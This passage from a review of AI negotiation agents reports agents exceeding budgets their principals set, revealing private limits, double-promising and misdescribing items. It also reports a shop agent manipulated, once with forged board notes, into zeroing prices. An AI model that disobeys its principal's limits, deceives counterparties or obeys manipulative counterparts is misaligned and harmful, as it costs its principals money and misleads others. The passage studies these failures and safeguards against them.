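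The sellers started with the correct value for their beans, so an error in the principal model can't explain why they were vulnerable. A wrong counterpart model can't explain it on its own either, because a seller who believes that the buyer can pay only $2 should walk away. A false claim that the beans will soon be worthless is more dangerous, because it changes the agent's estimate of what its own principal has to lose.

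Huang and colleagues suggest that the vulnerability comes from training. Reward models learn from human judgements about what counts as a threat, and people rarely think to guard against tactics that wouldn't fool a person. The researchers think the models' training text leaves out these tactics and human testers overlook them too. If they are right, the training reward covers familiar manipulation but gives the agent little guidance about unfamiliar kinds.

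The experiment didn't test this hypothesis. Nobody changed a reward model or retrained an agent on the odd tactics to see whether the losses stopped. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why Qwen3-4B made losses 34 times as often as GPT-5, since human judgements presumably helped to train both. A small model may be worse at keeping track of its own limit.

### Agents that break a stated limit

Agents also make bad deals when nobody is trying to trick them. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another, and with copies of themselves, over products including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget and instructions never to exceed it, while the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost and instructions never to sell below cost.

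The researchers ran negotiations over 50 products at five budget levels. For a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and a wholesale cost of $21,596, the highest budget would be $32,394 (20% above retail) and the lowest $17,277 (20% below cost). At the lowest level, no price satisfies both sides, so any deal breaks at least one agent's instructions.

| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller sold below cost |
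|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These are shares of all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal. No buyer overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price, so the rates were higher at the three lower budget levels, averaging nearly 20% for Qwen2.5-7B. A model can also have a low rate because it closes few deals. GPT-4o-mini closed fewer than most models, so it had fewer chances to overspend.

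The prompts gave the correct limits, so the table shows how often agents disobeyed them, which is separate from reward error. If a developer writes a learned reservation value into a prompt, the principal faces the risk that the value is wrong as well as the risk that the agent ignores it.

The different budgets also give some idea of what happens when the limit is wrong. If a principal would pay at most the retail price but the agent's model puts the limit 20% higher, the agent has the same instructions as the agents with the highest budget. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with larger budgets bargained less hard. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points across the budget levels, or about $2,400 on the Camry. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since an agent with a small budget can only accept low prices.

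When given large budgets, some agents paid more than the retail price. In the dialogues the researchers examined, this often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then based its price on the budget. An overstated budget can therefore cost the principal money even if the agent never exceeds it.

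All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, in a simulated second-hand market with 100 agents. After 30 simulated days, the researchers put each tested model in charge of 20 of the agents for another week. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. When the researchers added deal targets and a deadline, agreed deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, and every model made more of these double promises.

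This is fairly direct evidence of what can happen when a principal gives an agent the wrong objective. Sellers usually want money and a good reputation, and the number of deals is only a proxy for these. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the targets from the effect of the deadline.

In a third condition, the agents had instructions to exploit other traders. Of the deals that the tested sellers agreed to, the share that went through with an item that was unavailable or in worse condition than claimed rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from sales of items that the sellers never had, so a developer who judged the agents by their earnings would have preferred the dishonest ones.

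### Shops run by an AI agent

The best-known losses outside simulations come from case reports on two small shops. The reports have no comparison group, and many of the customers enjoyed making the agent fail.

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. The prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told the agent to generate profits. The stated objective was therefore right, so something else must explain the shop's losses.

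According to Anthropic, the shop's value fell most sharply because Claudius bought metal cubes and priced them below cost. It had quoted prices without doing any research. The most likely explanation is a missing tool, since a program that looked up the purchase cost before each quote would have prevented the loss.

Customers also talked Claudius into discounts and free items. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers, as one of them pointed out. Claudius agreed to stop giving out discount codes but was offering them again within days. It gave the discounts because it was gullible, and may have resumed them because of poor memory.

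Anthropic speculates that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the training reward contributed to the problem, even though the prompt was correct. A chatbot learns to satisfy the person it is talking to, who is usually its principal, but in a shop that person is its counterpart in the negotiation.

Other mistakes don't fit this explanation. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Poor business judgement seems the more likely cause, since Claudius wasn't being gullible or too generous. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, a factual error that a better description of the principal's preferences would not have prevented.

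The agent later ran a shop in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where Stern recalls colleagues teasing it and working together to outsmart it. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that nearly 70 journalists took part and twice persuaded it to cut all prices to zero, first by appealing to its supposed communist roots and then by showing it forged notes of a board meeting that suspended its AI supervisor's authority. The agent also approved a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, all of which the shop gave away, and it finished more than $1,000 in debt.

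In the first case, the agent's gullibility let customers replace the owner's goal with their own. An agent that keeps its goals as text alongside its customers' messages may always be somewhat vulnerable to this. The forged notes worked partly because the agent apparently had no reliable way to check them with the real board.

Among other changes in the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic added an AI supervisor. Its rules set a minimum margin of 50% and required its approval for every financial decision. Anthropic reports that the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The Decoder describes the shop as moving towards profitability but calls the supervisor's results mixed.

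Andon Labs had also given Claudius better tools, so the improvement may not be due to the supervisor alone. If both agents learned to be agreeable in training, the supervisor is a weak check on Claudius. The stakes are also growing, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

### Limits in code and rule-based arbiters

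A more reliable safeguard is a program outside the language model that blocks any deal beyond a set limit. It would have prevented every over-budget purchase in Zhu and colleagues' tests. It would also have kept the newsroom shop from cutting its prices to zero, as long as the journalists couldn't persuade the agent to change the limit.

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system for negotiating freight prices in which ordinary code calculates every number and the language model only writes the messages. A counterpart who wins over the model may therefore get a friendlier reply, but this won't improve the price they are offered.

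A rule-based arbiter goes further still by setting the price for both sides. The technology company Cognizant has built a demonstration, which Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes. The buyer's side enters a spending ceiling B, and the seller's side enters the lowest price it will take, S. Neither sees the other's number. The arbiter then calculates:

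U = the lower of B and the list price

price = (U + S) / 2, if S is no higher than U; otherwise there is no deal

This is the Nash bargaining solution when only price matters and both sides value each dollar equally. In Cognizant's example, the seller's floor is $910, the buyer's ceiling is $1,000 and the list price is $1,050, so the price is $955, halfway between the floor and the ceiling. The next table shows what happens when the buyer's true ceiling is still $1,000 but the system has the wrong figure for it.

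| Ceiling entered | Price | Buyer's true gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | no deal | $0 | $0 |
| $950 | $930 | $70 | $20 |
| $1,000 | $955 | $45 | $45 |
| $1,100 | $980 | $20 | $70 |

The code enforces whatever ceiling it receives, even if it is wrong. The list price limits the damage from a ceiling that is too high, because even a ceiling of $5,000 would give a price of $980. With a higher list price, a ceiling of $1,200 would give a price of $1,055, which is $55 more than the buyer should ever pay.

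As in the earlier price example, the buyer gains by understating its limit only because the seller has entered its true floor. Cognizant acknowledges that its rule doesn't stop either side from misreporting its limit, and that the final price can reveal information about the private limits. A seller with a floor of $910 who receives $955 can work out that the buyer's ceiling was 2 × 955 − 910 = $1,000. If the same buyer comes back, the seller can enter a floor of $990 and receive $995, leaving the buyer a gain of only $5.

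The arbiter gives better protection against manipulation during the negotiation. Cognizant doesn't let the language-model agents fill in the binding numbers, so a persuasive seller can't talk the buyer's agent into a higher ceiling. But the rule covers only price, so it doesn't protect other terms, such as the warranty. Cognizant is also describing its own demonstration, and reports worked examples but no trial results.

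### Human approval

Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) and Microsoft used both software checks and human approval when their agents negotiated the sale of a US Treasury bill, a form of short-term government debt. Software can check the numbers, and a person may also notice that something is missing from the deal. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* reports that Microsoft's treasury department told its agent what would count as a satisfactory trade. BNY's software restricted what the agents could do and whom they could deal with, and let both sides confirm that they understood the terms the same way. The agents then agreed on a price, and people approved the trade.

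The people approving this trade probably had an easy job because Treasury bills are standardised and widely traded, so they could compare the agents' price with the market's. A camera buyer has no such benchmark for the value of a warranty. PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys* reports that the system also records the agents' messages, the automatic checks and the human decisions. This record could expose false reports like those Pan and colleagues found, but only if the person approving the deal reads it.

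The trade was a proof of concept. It shows that two firms' agents can complete a negotiation within set limits, but The Business Times doesn't report the agreed price or what human traders would have obtained, so its report doesn't show whether the result was good for either firm.

If agents make thousands of deals, people can't examine each one. JPMorgan and the South Korean company Hyundai Card tested a way to divide the work between agents and people in simulated currency trades. Singh reports in *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals* that the system automatically carried out requests within the authorised limits and either rejected the others or sent them to a person.

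Having people review only unusual deals saves time but is likely to miss many errors in the principal model. If the camera buyer's agent overlooks the warranty and agrees to pay $450, nobody reviews the deal because the price is well below the $500 limit. To catch such errors, a firm would also have to have people review a random sample of ordinary deals.

The person approving a deal must be willing to refuse it. Project Vend's AI supervisor approved almost nine in ten requests for leniency, and a tired human might do the same. Many finance chiefs seem unwilling to rely on approval at all. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 47% said they would not give AI agents any access to treasury management.

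### What commercial reports leave out

Some companies already use negotiation agents with customers or suppliers, but their public reports contain little that would reveal errors in the agents' reward models. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that bargains for sellers on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace in China. The paper reports that thousands of sellers have tested the agent but gives no sales figures from those tests.

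The measured results rely on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the two sides had reached a deal and at what price. The full system reached a deal in 69.3% of cases, compared with 55.3% for a simpler language-model agent. Most of the improvement came from adding a step that works out the buyer's current offer from the chat, which alone brought the rate to 68.2%. This gives some support to handling prices separately from conversation, although a language model also performs the added step.

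Kong and colleagues measure price as the share of the gap between the seller's lowest acceptable price and the asking price that the seller keeps. The full system raised this share from 4.8% to 15.4%. For an item listed at 100 yuan with a lowest acceptable price of 60, that would raise the sale price from about 62 yuan to about 66.

The measure can't fall below zero, so selling for 40 yuan counts the same as selling for 60. Bergemann and colleagues trained their agents with a reward that had a similar flaw, but here the flaw is in the evaluation, so it could hide harmful deals from the developers. The measure also assumes that the seller entered the right lowest price. A seller who would want at least 80 yuan but carelessly enters 60 could lose money on a sale that the evaluation counts as a success.

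Walmart has used chatbots to negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, and the fashion retailer ASOS has used one to haggle with customers. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) mention both in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* but give no results for either. Even a high agreement rate or a large saving would not show how well Walmart's agent represented Walmart.

Suppose a retailer's agent accepts slower deliveries in exchange for a 2% discount, and its reward model ignores delivery time. If the delays cost the retailer 3% of what it pays the supplier, the retailer will report a 2% saving even though it has lost 1% overall. Deals that an agent turns down are even harder to judge because they produce no costs or savings to measure.

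Fu and colleagues' own experiment shows another way a deployed agent can go wrong. Participants divided 100 points with either another person or a GPT-based agent, taking turns to make offers over up to three stages. They offered more to people than to the agent. A company that builds its counterpart model from records of people bargaining with each other may therefore overestimate how much customers will offer its agent. Participants were also more willing to accept unfair offers from the agent if its earnings might go to another person, so an agent's results may depend on whether customers know whom it represents.

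The most important omission from these reports is the principal's true utility. Companies could estimate it by asking the people who use the goods to compare a random sample of accepted and rejected offers without knowing which ones the agent chose. The participants' rankings in Project Swap and Project Deal served a similar purpose. A company could then rerun the negotiations in simulation with the corrected preferences and measure how much utility the principal lost because of the agent's original model.
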